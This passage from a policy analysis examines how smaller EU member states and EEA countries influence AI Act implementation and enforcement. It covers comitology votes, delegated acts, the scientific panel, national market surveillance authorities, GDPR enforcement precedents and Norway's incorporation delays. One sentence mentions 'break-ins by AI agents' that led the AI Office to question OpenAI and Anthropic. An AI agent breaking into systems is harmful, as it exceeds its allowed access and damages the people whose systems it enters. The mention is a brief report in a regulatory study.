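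This third exception is the most useful to smaller states because fourteen of them could stop a draft without a large state's help. The Commission would then have to drop the draft, submit an amended version to the committee within two months, or take the original to an appeal committee within one month.

The appeal committee also consists of representatives of the member states and votes by qualified majority. But opposition from a simple majority has no special effect there, and if the committee gives no opinion, the Commission may adopt the act. Fourteen small states can therefore delay a draft and perhaps get concessions, but they cannot be sure of stopping it.

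The EU's 2023 decision on the weedkiller glyphosate shows how the Commission can act when member states deadlock. Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against renewing its approval, and several states, including Germany and France, abstained, so there was no qualified majority for or against. Because the decision concerned health, the Commission had to go to the appeal committee, which also gave no opinion. The Commission then renewed the approval for ten years.

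A government could argue that rules on testing dangerous AI models also protect human safety, so "no opinion" should block them too. This argument is plausible for some acts, but less so for an act that mainly regulates procedure. Even if the argument succeeded, it could at most lead to an appeal.

### The rules on model evaluations and fines

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the most important implementing act for frontier models so far, covers model evaluations and the procedure for fining providers. It went through the examination procedure and entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the European Commission's enforcement powers began.

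The regulation gives the Commission considerable discretion. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can request the model's source code and weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. It can ask for at least as much access as the company's own employees have, and can require the company to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

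According to its preamble, the regulation is "in accordance with the opinion" of the committee. This is the standard wording for a favourable opinion, so a qualified majority must have supported the text. The wording does not show how individual states voted or whether any of them secured changes before the vote. The Commission had held a public consultation on the draft, so a change between the draft and the final text might have come from a company or a campaign group instead of a government.

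Governments may have another chance with a similar act on AI systems. In October the Commission published a draft on how the AI Office will conduct proceedings about the systems it supervises, such as ChatGPT. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Office would have five years to impose a fine, and that any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to ten years in total.

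This draft is an implementing act, so it would normally go to the same committee. During the talks on the 2026 amendment, eleven governments, nine of them from outside the five largest states, raised doubts about parts of the AI Office's new role. They would need three more to reach a simple majority, but their objections differed widely, so they would struggle to agree on what to oppose. The committee also can't use an implementing act to undo the law's division of supervision.

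### Delegated acts and the computing threshold

The Commission must adopt a delegated act to change the threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations above which a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. It can also use delegated acts to add other indicators, which may become necessary if developers build equally capable models with less computing.

The Commission consults experts from every member state while preparing a delegated act, but it does not need their approval, and no committee votes on the act. After adopting it, the Commission sends it to the Council and the Parliament, which have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

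The Council needs more votes to object than to pass an ordinary law. Because it is not acting on a Commission proposal, at least 72% of its members (20 of 27) must support the objection, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The 22 states outside the five largest have enough votes together, but they would need at least two of the large states to meet the population requirement.

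| What governments want to do | Votes needed | Could smaller states do it alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny an implementing act a favourable opinion | 13 states that do not support it, or at least 4 with more than 35% of the population | Yes, with 13 states | Commission may usually adopt it anyway |
| Oppose an implementing act by simple majority | 14 states against | Yes | Commission must amend it, appeal or give up |
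| Give an unfavourable opinion on an implementing act | 15 states with 65% of the population | No | Commission must amend it, appeal or give up |
| Object to a delegated act in the Council | 20 states with 65% of the population | No | The act does not enter into force |

The Council has occasionally had enough votes to object, as in 2019, when it rejected a delegated act that favoured wifi over mobile networks for communication between cars. The Parliament can also reject a delegated act on its own, by a majority of all its members. A small state that is worried about a higher computing threshold might therefore do better to talk to the Parliament than to look for nineteen other governments to join its objection.

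Governments can use an objection to block a delegated act, but not to amend it or to make the Commission adopt one. If Denmark thought the computing threshold was too high and the Commission disagreed, there would be no delegated act to vote on.

A government that loses can challenge the rule in court, but only on legal grounds. Austria challenged a 2022 delegated act that classified some nuclear and gas projects as sustainable investments, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in 2025.

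Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's version, the Commission must adopt more delegated acts by August 2027 to specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because product safety laws already provide equal or better protection. These acts will affect high-risk products more than frontier models.

### The scientific panel

The scientific panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models, and governments have no seats on it. The Commission chooses its members for their expertise and independence from AI companies, and must ensure a fair balance of gender and geography. In June 2026 it appointed 60 experts for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries.

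The panel's main formal power is the "qualified alert" under Article 90, which it can send to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission informs the Board and may then demand information, evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk.

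An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, but the panel's 60 specialists are harder to ignore than one small regulator, and they do not have to tie their concern to a case on a national market. An official in Tallinn worried about a new model might get further by convincing the panel than by sending the AI Office a request.

The experts can also influence investigations without issuing an alert. After the break-ins by AI agents, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model, without a separate call for applications.

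National authorities can ask the experts for help with enforcement, although they may have to pay. This could be the panel's greatest benefit for a small authority. If Slovenia had to find out why the recruitment software from Ljubljana ranked women below men, it could hire an expert in language models for a few weeks instead of trying to recruit one permanently. But 60 part-time advisers are few for 27 countries and the AI Office, especially if several authorities need the same specialist after a major incident.

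### Technical standards

European standards matter more for high-risk systems than for frontier models. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has requested and officially recognised, are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21.

The members of the standards committees are national standards bodies, not governments. Each can send a delegation and comment on drafts, but formal votes on finished standards also take population into account, so Germany's vote counts for more than Malta's. The working groups that write the text have most of the influence. Employers usually pay for the experts' time and travel, which favours companies with large legal departments and countries with large technology companies.

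The AI Board's sub-group on standards gives smaller states a more equal say in which standards to request. According to the European Commission, each national delegation submitted one response for a report on future requests. But delegations were supposed to consult authorities, standards experts, industry and researchers first, which is a lot of work for an office that may have one person on the subject.

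### Equal votes and unequal preparation

Under the Board's rules, every delegation receives the same papers at the same time, normally seven days before a meeting but sometimes only three. A large ministry can divide them among specialists in law, cybersecurity and machine learning, while in a small one, one official may have to read them all and also prepare for the committee on implementing acts.

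The rules on written votes are even harder on a small office. The AI Office can set a deadline as short as five working days, and a state that does not answer counts as agreeing, even if its staff were too busy to read the document.

Attending in person costs a Cypriot official much more than a Belgian one, and the Commission refunds travel only in exceptional cases, for no more than one person per state. Online meetings reduce this expense. The AI Office can also limit each delegation to two people in the room, which prevents large states from filling it with experts, but it cannot limit how many people work on a delegation's position at home.

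The sub-groups add to the workload. In July 2025 the AI Office asked each government to name a representative and a substitute for each of the two permanent groups, according to the European Commission's *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025). Governments that had not yet chosen their authorities were to nominate someone provisionally.

Even so, a single member can influence the Board with a well-chosen proposal. In March 2025 one representative suggested a new sub-group to review the Board's own rules, several others supported the idea, and the Board set it up by consensus. Twenty months later, the Board had new rules and was due to get an elected chair. The minutes do not name the member's country, but the proposal depended more on a good argument and a few allies than on a large staff.

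Frontier models are a harder subject for small delegations, which need technical knowledge to challenge what they hear. The AI Office's safety team briefed the Board on new developments in March 2025, and in November 2026 Board members discussed the latest capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Such briefings are valuable to a government that cannot test models itself, but they leave it dependent on the AI Office for much of the information it needs to judge the Office's work.

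## Whether national regulators have the means to enforce

A government that wants to take a dangerous AI product off its market needs an authority with the legal power to act and staff who can examine the product. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the AI Act, and most missed the deadline.

### Who has named an authority

The European Commission publishes a list of single points of contact, the authorities that deal with the public and other governments on each country's behalf. Marcelin noted that in March 2026 the list covered eight of the 27 member states. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* names them as Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Six of the eight are smaller states. The choices of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still awaiting final adoption at home.

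The list left out Denmark, Finland and Hungary, although each had named its authorities in national law by January. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, uses a better test in its tracker. It checks whether a state has both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. On 17 June 2026, nine states had both. Twelve had only one of the two, or a bill or an announcement, and six had none of these.

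A missing authority matters even though the act applies directly. If a company in Zagreb had used a banned form of emotion recognition on its staff that June, it would have broken the law, but nobody in Croatia had the job of investigating or fining it under the act. A country without a contact point would also struggle to ask the AI Office to look into ChatGPT, because the formal request has to go through one.

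Ireland's parliament passed a full enforcement law in July, but Denmark has turned out to be less prepared than it looked in June. The tracker counted Denmark as complete because a 2025 law had named three authorities, but that law mainly covered the prohibitions, which applied first. The government's bill for the rest of the act lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026. When the transparency duties began to apply in August, the responsible ministry was still working out who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

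Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, complained that people who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to report it. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry pointed out that companies could not delay compliance until the next parliamentary year, when the ministry hoped to bring the bill back.

The number of complete states may still have grown by December. Poland's lower house had passed its law on 11 June, and the German cabinet had sent a bill to parliament in February. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a survey of 30 countries dated 1 September, found governance still undefined only in Bulgaria and Iceland. Its measure is more generous than the tracker's, because it credits Austria, Belgium and Estonia with a model of supervision, although none of the three had formally appointed an authority in June.

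### Were smaller states slower?

Sorted by population, the Future of Life Institute's results show that smaller states made up all six of the states with no authority in June and eight of the nine that had finished. Small size alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why some governments fell behind.

| Group of states | Both authorities | Partly done | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five largest, Romania and the Netherlands (7) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
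| Smaller states from Belgium to Austria (7) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The thirteen least populous | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The least populous states were the quickest group. Seven of the nine finished states were among the thirteen least populous, and a random spread over the 27 would put seven or more there only about 4% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence because it depends on the population cutoff. If all twenty smaller states are compared with the other seven, the gap would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time. So there is no sign that small states were slower overall, and only modest evidence that the smallest were faster.

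The legal route seems to explain delays in appointing authorities better than population does. Hungary appointed its authorities by government decree, and Ireland appointed its first ones by statutory instrument, a kind of ministerial order. Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Czechia and Luxembourg chose to go through parliament. Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, introduced its bill in December 2024 and had not passed it eighteen months later. Belgium and Austria may have had a further difficulty because they are federal states, where the national government has to agree with the regions on how to divide responsibilities.

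Digital experience did not help much either. Estonia, which is known for its online public services, had appointed nobody by June.

A quick appointment is weak evidence of good supervision. All 27 governments have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, including nine in Bulgaria and nineteen in Austria, but they could do this by listing existing equality bodies and ombudsmen. A market surveillance authority needs new powers, a system of fines and staff who understand the technology, and a government can name one long before any of these are in place.

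### One authority or fifteen

The act lets each state decide how many authorities to have. Cabas Arráiz classes two thirds of the 30 countries as "federated", meaning they spread the work over existing regulators, and just over a quarter as centralised. The centralised group includes Germany and Spain as well as Malta and Luxembourg, and not all small countries have chosen a single office. The classification is rough in places. For example, it counts the Netherlands as centralised, although the Dutch government's bill of April 2026 gives the work to ten sectoral authorities.

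Six smaller states show the range. The table follows the Future of Life Institute's tracker, with the later changes in Ireland and Denmark.

| State | Coordinating authority | Who checks AI systems | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | AI Office of Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Full law in operation since 31 July 2026 |
| Finland | Transport and Communications Agency | Existing product and sector regulators | Law in force since January 2026 |
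| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government | The agency, the data protection authority and the Court Administration | Law of 2025 in force; bill for the remaining rules lapsed |
| Malta | Malta Digital Innovation Authority | The authority and the data protection commissioner | Authorities designated |
| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority | The same authority | Authorities designated |
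| Luxembourg | National Commission for Data Protection | Mainly the same commission | Bill pending in June 2026 |

Ireland has gone furthest in spreading out the work. It named 15 authorities in September 2025, and its government announced that Ireland was among the few member states fully ready to enforce the rules (Euronews, 2025). The authorities include the central bank, the data protection authority and the regulator of medicines and medical devices. A law passed in summer 2026 added an office to coordinate them. Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) notes that the bill went through parliament under an accelerated procedure and without amendment. The law took effect on 31 July, according to IoD Ireland's *AI Round Up EU and Irish Developments*, two days before the transparency duties did.

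The new AI Office of Ireland is an independent statutory body. Paul Byrne became its first chief executive, and its board includes Alan Smeaton, an emeritus professor of computing (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026*, 2026). Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, promised that the law would give the other authorities the tools they needed to investigate and penalise companies (Connaught Telegraph, *Government announce Artificial Intelligence Bill*, 2026).

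This design lets regulators use what they already know. The central bank, for example, understands how lenders judge customers, which gives it an advantage when it examines credit-scoring software. But few of the 15 regulators are likely to have their own machine-learning specialists. An Irish Times editorial (2026) described the approach as spreading the burden widely. This could leave no regulator treating AI enforcement as its main job. Much will depend on whether the central office employs technical staff whom the others can borrow, or only organises meetings.

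Finland has a similar model without a new office. As in Ireland, many authorities may punish the same conduct differently. To address this, Finland lets each authority impose fines of up to €100,000 by itself, and a joint board decides on anything larger.

Malta and Lithuania concentrate enforcement work. Malta set up its Digital Innovation Authority in 2018 to certify blockchain technology, and the authority later began certifying AI systems on a voluntary basis, so it had some experience of examining software before the AI Act existed. Lithuania gave market surveillance to its telecoms regulator and has started pilots of a regulatory sandbox. Companies in these countries know which regulator to contact, and the few experts work in one place. But a telecoms regulator then has to judge software for hospitals and schools, fields it may know very little about.

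The act requires all these authorities to be independent and impartial. Ireland's new office is easier to reconcile with that requirement than Hungary's market surveillance authority, which is the minister for enterprise development. A minister whose job is to help companies grow has an obvious reason to be lenient with them.

On paper, the penalties are severe in every member state. States must allow fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Malta's authority could therefore fine a company a larger share of its turnover for a prohibited practice than the Commission can fine the provider of a frontier model.

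### Counting the staff

Governments must report to the Commission every two years on how much money and staff their authorities have. The AI Act doesn't require them to publish these reports, so it is much easier to find out which office is responsible for AI than how many people work on it. The best public figures come from the Commission's argument for taking over part of the authorities' work.

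That case included the estimate of 53 full-time posts for the AI Office against 117 for the national authorities. According to the Commission's December 2025 presentation (Council of the European Union copy), 15 of the 53 could come from elsewhere in the Commission, leaving 38 to recruit. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported the same number of extra staff for the AI Office on 31 July, so the Commission seems to have got the posts it wanted.

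Going from 117 posts to 53 is a reduction of 64, or 55%. A reduction that large is plausible because each country would otherwise repeat much of the same work. Someone in every country would have to read ChatGPT's documentation and follow its updates, and just two people in each of the 27 states would add up to 54 posts.

Small states would bear most of this duplication. If governments shared the 117 posts according to population, Germany would provide about 22, Ireland between one and two, and Malta about a seventh of one, which is too little to hire a specialist in language models. If every state provided the same number instead, each would need between four and five, a small team for Germany but a large new expense for Malta. Ireland's share, divided among its 15 authorities, would be less than a third of a post each.

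There are two reasons to treat the comparison with caution. First, the Commission was asking for these powers when it made the estimate and had an interest in showing that central supervision would be cheaper. Second, the 117 posts cover only the work that has moved to Brussels. Member states still need people for every other AI system on their markets and for the inspections that the AI Office may ask them to carry out.

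A separate group of staff deals with the dangers of frontier models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. By late September the office's AI safety unit had about 40, according to a New York Times report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Of the AI Office's units, this one most needs people who can test a model for dangerous abilities.

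Forty people is a small staff to follow OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the main Chinese developers, all of which release new models several times a year. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number to 160 by 2030. The article predicts that enforcement will depend mainly on complaints until then, because a team this small cannot check companies systematically.

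A national regulator can be larger than the AI Office's safety unit. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has more than 200 staff, at least five times as many as that unit, in a country with about 1.2% of the EU's population. Luxembourg's data protection authority has roughly 60, and under the government's bill it would also oversee AI. Both countries hired more people than they needed to protect their own residents because EU law had made them responsible for supervising some of the world's largest companies. Data protection is therefore the best available evidence of how small regulators cope with such companies.

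### The one-stop shop

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. A company that handles personal data across several countries deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment, usually its European headquarters. For Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn that country is Ireland, and for Amazon it is Luxembourg. EU officials call this arrangement the one-stop shop.

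1. The authority of the host country, known as the lead authority, investigates. Complaints that people make elsewhere in the EU reach it through their own national authorities.
2. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection.
3. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, in which each country has one vote. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it cannot reach two thirds in time.
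4. The lead authority issues the final decision, and must follow the Board on the disputed points.

A small state can influence GDPR enforcement in two ways. It can lead a case if the company has based itself there, and it can vote to overrule another country's lead authority, with Malta's vote counting as much as Germany's. The AI Act also created a board whose members have equal votes, but that board can only advise the AI Office.

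### Ireland's and Luxembourg's record

Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined large online platforms about €4.0 billion between December 2020 and May 2025. The largest fine, €1.2 billion, was against Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The Commission also fined TikTok €345 million in 2023 and €530 million in 2025, and LinkedIn €310 million in 2024.

Regulators in other countries played a large part in these results. Eight of the Irish cases went to the European board because other authorities objected to Ireland's draft decisions, and the board demanded changes in all eight. Several of these drafts proposed a range for the fine.

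| Case | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalised advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, personalised advertising (2023) | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| Facebook, transfers of data to the US (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

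Under Ireland's draft decisions, the companies would have paid at most €109 million in these five cases. The final fines came to more than €1.8 billion. The last case accounts for two thirds of that, but the other four fines together were still more than five times the drafts' maximum total. Ireland set the final amounts itself after the board told it to go higher.

The board also told Ireland to open wider investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data. Ireland thought the board had no right to give such orders and challenged them in court, but lost in January 2025.

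Luxembourg's record rests on one case. In 2021 its authority fined Amazon €746 million over personalised advertising, then the largest GDPR fine, after a French campaign group complained on behalf of some 10,000 people. The European board did not have to vote on the case. A Luxembourg court upheld the fine in March 2025, and Amazon appealed again. Most of Luxembourg's other fines have been in the thousands of euros, mainly against local organisations. The Amazon case shows that a regulator with a few dozen staff can see a case against one of the world's largest companies through to a decision, though a single case cannot show that the authority is generally tough.

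### The dispute about slowness and leniency

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported in *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) that Ireland was the lead authority in 164 major cases and had sent other countries a draft decision in only four. That spring Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner, complained that Ireland had closed none of the more than 50 complaints about WhatsApp his office had forwarded. The European Parliament asked the Commission to take Ireland to court for failing to enforce the law.

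Critics suspected that the delay was deliberate, because American technology companies bring Ireland jobs and a large share of its corporation tax. The companies can also afford to contest every step of a case, which gives even an honest regulator a reason to avoid opening one.

The Irish authority replied that counting draft decisions was misleading. It had settled many complaints by getting the company to give people what they wanted, which is quicker than a formal inquiry. The large inquiries had to be thorough because the companies would challenge any mistake in court. Later it could also point to its fines, which totalled more than those of any other authority in Europe.

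The answer about thoroughness has some merit. Companies do not have to pay Irish fines until a court confirms them, and they have appealed nearly all the large ones, so by 2025 Ireland had collected only about €20 million of the €4 billion. Badly prepared decisions would have brought in even less. But the €4 billion total is weak evidence that Ireland is tough, since nearly half of it comes from the five cases in the table, where Ireland had wanted much lower fines.

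Limited funding explains part of the delay. The authority had about 30 staff in 2014, before the GDPR, and by 2023 it had more than 200 and a budget of over €25 million. Most of the large fines came several years after this growth began. A small state that sets up an AI authority in 2026 should therefore not expect it to handle difficult cases before the end of the decade, unless it can borrow experienced staff.

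A shortage of staff can't explain why Ireland proposed such low fines, because proposing a higher fine takes no more work. Pressure from other countries over the fines seems to have worked. The last four large fines up to May 2025, two against Meta, one against LinkedIn and one against TikTok, went through without a board vote. Either Ireland had moved towards the other countries' standards or it had learned to settle disagreements earlier.

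Authorities outside a company's host country have sometimes acted without waiting for the lead authority. In July 2023 the data protection authority of Norway, a country of 5.5 million people, temporarily banned Meta from using Norwegians' behaviour to target advertising without valid consent. Although it was not Meta's lead authority, it could use an urgent procedure that lets any authority act on its own territory for up to three months. It fined Meta about €90,000 for each day that the company ignored the ban. It then asked the European board to extend the ban, and in October the board told Ireland to impose it across the European Economic Area.

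The EU has also tried to speed up lead authorities. Under new procedural rules that apply from April 2027, they will normally have 15 months to send out a draft decision in a cross-border case, with more time for the most complex ones.

### What Ireland keeps

The AI Act gives no member state a lead role of this kind. The AI Office supervises models and most systems built by the models' developers. Each national authority can act against other products on its market, wherever the provider is based. For example, a Portuguese regulator that finds a dangerous recruitment tool from a Dublin company can act without waiting for the Irish authorities.

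This removes the bottleneck that critics of the GDPR complained about, and with it most of Ireland's influence as a host. Irish negotiators tried to preserve some of that influence in talks on the 2026 amendment, with little success. The host state mainly keeps its right to be told about the AI Office's requests, inspections and incident reports. Irish officials may therefore learn more than others about the AI Office's work, but they cannot decide the outcome.

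Ireland has lost much less authority outside the AI Act, because the GDPR still applies to AI companies. These companies train their models on enormous amounts of text, some of which contains personal data. Meta, Google and X have their European headquarters in Dublin, and OpenAI made an Irish company responsible for its European users' data in 2024.

In June 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta did so for almost a year. That August the authority went to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and X agreed to stop using the disputed posts. These are among the clearest cases of a smaller state changing what the developer of a large AI model did.

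The authority could act because Irish law let it ask the court for an urgent order, and because both companies wanted to keep using data from Europe. However, data protection law covers only some of the concerns about frontier models. It can keep a person's posts out of a training set, but it does little to stop a model from helping someone attack a power grid if the model learned how from technical manuals.

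Ireland's role also depends on where companies base themselves. They can move their headquarters to another member state, and a frontier developer without an establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can act against it. Italy's did so in March 2023, when it temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month.

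### Sharing people and equipment

The AI Act has several ways for small authorities to pool their resources, though most of them only give governments permission to cooperate.

Sandboxes are the most developed area of cooperation. Each member state should have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned, according to Marcelin's updated timeline for the European Parliament. A state can set one up jointly with others, or take part in an existing one that gives its companies equivalent access. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could therefore run a single sandbox and share experts. According to the Council of the European Union's copy of the Commission's presentation, such cooperation is voluntary, and the Commission and governments are to work out the practical arrangements in the AI Board. Governments compared experiences with sandboxes and market surveillance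 at the Board on 18 November, according to Uuk.

Joint sandboxes would do little to improve oversight of frontier models. National sandboxes are not allowed to cover the systems that the AI Office supervises, so Lithuania cannot use its own to study how ChatGPT behaves. The amendment provides for the AI Office to run a separate EU sandbox for those systems. Officials could still use what they learn in a national sandbox to judge products that local companies build on a frontier model.

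Since 2023 the EU and national governments have funded four networks of facilities where developers can try out AI in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities, but their main customers are companies. To support regulators, Article 84 of the act requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure", which can test products for national authorities and give them technical advice. This could help a country like Malta more than several new posts would, because its regulators would not have to buy the computing power or keep specialists busy between cases. The scientific panel's experts can also provide some of the missing expertise.

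Joint investigations are optional. National authorities and the Commission can propose one when a type of high-risk system presents a serious risk in at least two countries, and the AI Office helps coordinate it. Authorities will have little to investigate jointly until the main rules for these systems apply in December 2027. Under the EU's general law on product checks, authorities can also ask each other for information and help with enforcement.

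Letting regulators choose a lead authority themselves would go further. The AI Act doesn't provide for this, but consumer protection law does. When a company seems to be breaking consumer law in many countries, the national authorities can pick one or two of their number to coordinate the case. Sweden's and Ireland's consumer authorities led the talks with TikTok after a complaint about hidden advertising to children, and in 2022 the company agreed to change how it labels paid content. Other authorities had agreed to let these two smaller states lead, whereas under the GDPR Ireland got the lead because the company was established there.

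EU medicines regulation takes this idea further. The European Medicines Agency asks experts from two national agencies to assess each new drug for the whole Union and pays the agencies for the work. This lets a small agency specialise and earn enough to keep its experts. Under a similar system for AI, Finland might examine hiring software for the whole Union while Denmark examined tools for schools.

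Governments could try this informally through the AI Board's sub-group for market surveillance authorities, but each authority would remain legally responsible for its own market. A Belgian official could not rely on Finland's findings alone if a company in Antwerp challenged them in a Belgian court. Someone would also have to pay the Finnish authority, and the act has no provision on fees. Even so, the need for common practice is growing. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half now serve to apply the AI Act. Schrepel concludes that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do.

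## States that adopt the rules without a vote: the EEA and candidate countries

Norway could ban Meta's targeted advertising in 2023 because the GDPR applies there, even though Norway is not in the EU. The AI Act does not yet apply in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, so their authorities cannot enforce it. Candidate countries copy EU rules into their own law in the hope of joining, but no EU court can make them enforce those rules until they join. Neither group votes in the Council, but both have some say over when the rules take effect there and who enforces them.

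### How an EU law enters the EEA Agreement

EU laws do not apply automatically in the three EEA EFTA states, and each law has to go through several steps.

1. **Comments.** While the EU is still working on a law, the three states can send experts to the Commission's preparatory groups and submit joint written comments. Officials call this "decision shaping".
2. **Adaptations.** Once the EU has adopted the law, the three states check whether it falls within the agreement and which passages need different wording for countries outside the EU.
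3. **Joint Committee decision.** The EEA Joint Committee, in which the EU and the three states meet, adds the law to the agreement by consensus. The three must speak with one voice, so Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, can hold up a law for Norway.
4. **Parliamentary consent.** If the law requires new legislation or spending at home, a government can make the decision conditional on its parliament's approval under Article 103 of the agreement. Parliament should then decide within six months.
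5. **National law.** An EU regulation must become part of national law as it stands, apart from the agreed adaptations. Norway and Iceland need an act or a ministerial regulation for this, while in Liechtenstein the text applies directly.

The EEA Joint Committee can incorporate a simple act in a few months. In April 2026, it incorporated a decision on data protection in the United Kingdom that the Commission had adopted the previous December (EEA Joint Committee, 2026).

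The three states had little visible influence over the 2026 amendment through decision shaping. They had sent a joint comment on the Commission's "omnibus" proposals by October 2025, according to a progress report by the EEA Joint Committee (2025), but the Commission did not propose the AI amendment until November.

The EEA states outside the EU have more power to delay. The EU can suspend the affected part of the EEA Agreement if the two sides cannot agree on a law, so refusing openly is risky. Norway announced in 2011 that it would reject an EU directive on postal services, and a new government dropped the objection two years later. Leaving a law on the waiting list is much safer. A 2003 regulation on genetically modified food was still on it in 2026, according to Stortinget's *Informasjonspakke fra faggruppe på EØS/EU* (2026), a briefing for the Norwegian parliament's Europe committee.

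That list contained 595 acts in April 2026, only 20 fewer than the previous October, although the Joint Committee had incorporated 388 acts between November and May. New EU laws arrive almost as fast as the committee can deal with old ones. Parliaments add to the delay because in 26 cases they had missed the six-month deadline for giving their consent.

### Where the AI Act stands

The AI Act was not in the EEA Agreement at the start of December 2026. The page *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens* in Europalov, a Norwegian register of EU legislation, lists the consultations and reports on the act but no Joint Committee decision. The 2026 amendment cannot take effect in the EEA before the act it amends.

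The Commission did not mark its 2021 proposal as relevant to the EEA, but the Council added the label in its common position of December 2022. A Norwegian government working group agreed with the label a year later. Norway's ministry then called the act acceptable and promised to introduce it quickly, to avoid different rules from the EU. The government has therefore not been using the waiting list to keep the act out.

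The difficulty seems to be the adaptations. Legeforeningen, the Norwegian medical association, passed on a 2025 consultation text in which the ministry said negotiations on the Joint Committee decision were under way. The ministry named two problems: the act gives powers to the AI Office and covers police and justice matters that fall outside the EEA Agreement. In May 2026 the EEA Council, where ministers from both sides meet twice a year, stressed the importance of incorporating the AI Act along with the EU's two laws on online platforms and digital markets.

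Norway had planned to have its own AI law in force by late summer 2026. In August, Karianne Tung, then the digitalisation minister, told the news agency NTB that the government hoped to send a bill to parliament in spring 2027, depending partly on the talks with the EU (Estep (2026), in *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*). On 30 October the government opened a consultation on the changes in the amendment. Teige (2026) points out in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* that the consultation itself changes no Norwegian rules.

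The delay matters more for some parts of the act than for others. The main high-risk rules do not start in the EU until December 2027, so Norway could pass its bill in 2027 and still apply them on time. But the EU's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, so Norway will be more than two years late with those. The AI Act does not yet require a Norwegian shop to tell customers in Norway that they are talking to a chatbot. It does require this if the shop offers the same chatbot in Sweden, because the act covers any company whose AI systems are for use in the EU.

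Tung insisted that the delay did not leave AI unregulated, since Norway's privacy, criminal and copyright laws still apply. This is a fair answer for many harms but less convincing for frontier models, because none of those laws requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

Judging by other digital laws, the wait could be short or long. The GDPR entered the EEA Agreement in July 2018, less than two months after it began to apply in the EU. The Data Governance Act, a much less prominent data-sharing law, has applied in the EU since September 2023. Nkom's *Internet in Norway 2026* (2026) notes that the Norwegian government sent parliament a bill on it only in spring 2026 and had still not decided which authority would supervise it.

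### Laws and authorities in the three states

Norway has chosen its AI authorities before passing the law they will enforce. The Norwegian Government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* names Nkom, the telecoms regulator, as coordinating supervisor and assigns accreditation under the AI Act to the existing national accreditation body. A new unit called AI Norway will advise companies and run a sandbox.

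The choice followed *Governance structure for the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a study in which DFØ, the government's agency for public management, compared candidates for the coordinating role. DFØ saw the different kinds of AI expertise that supervisors would need as a challenge, and expected many existing regulators to get wider responsibilities. Norway's arrangement is much like Finland's, with a telecoms regulator coordinating others that know their own sectors. Nkom already describes itself as the coordinating authority and single point of contact, but for now it can only prepare and cannot use the act to order a company to withdraw a product.

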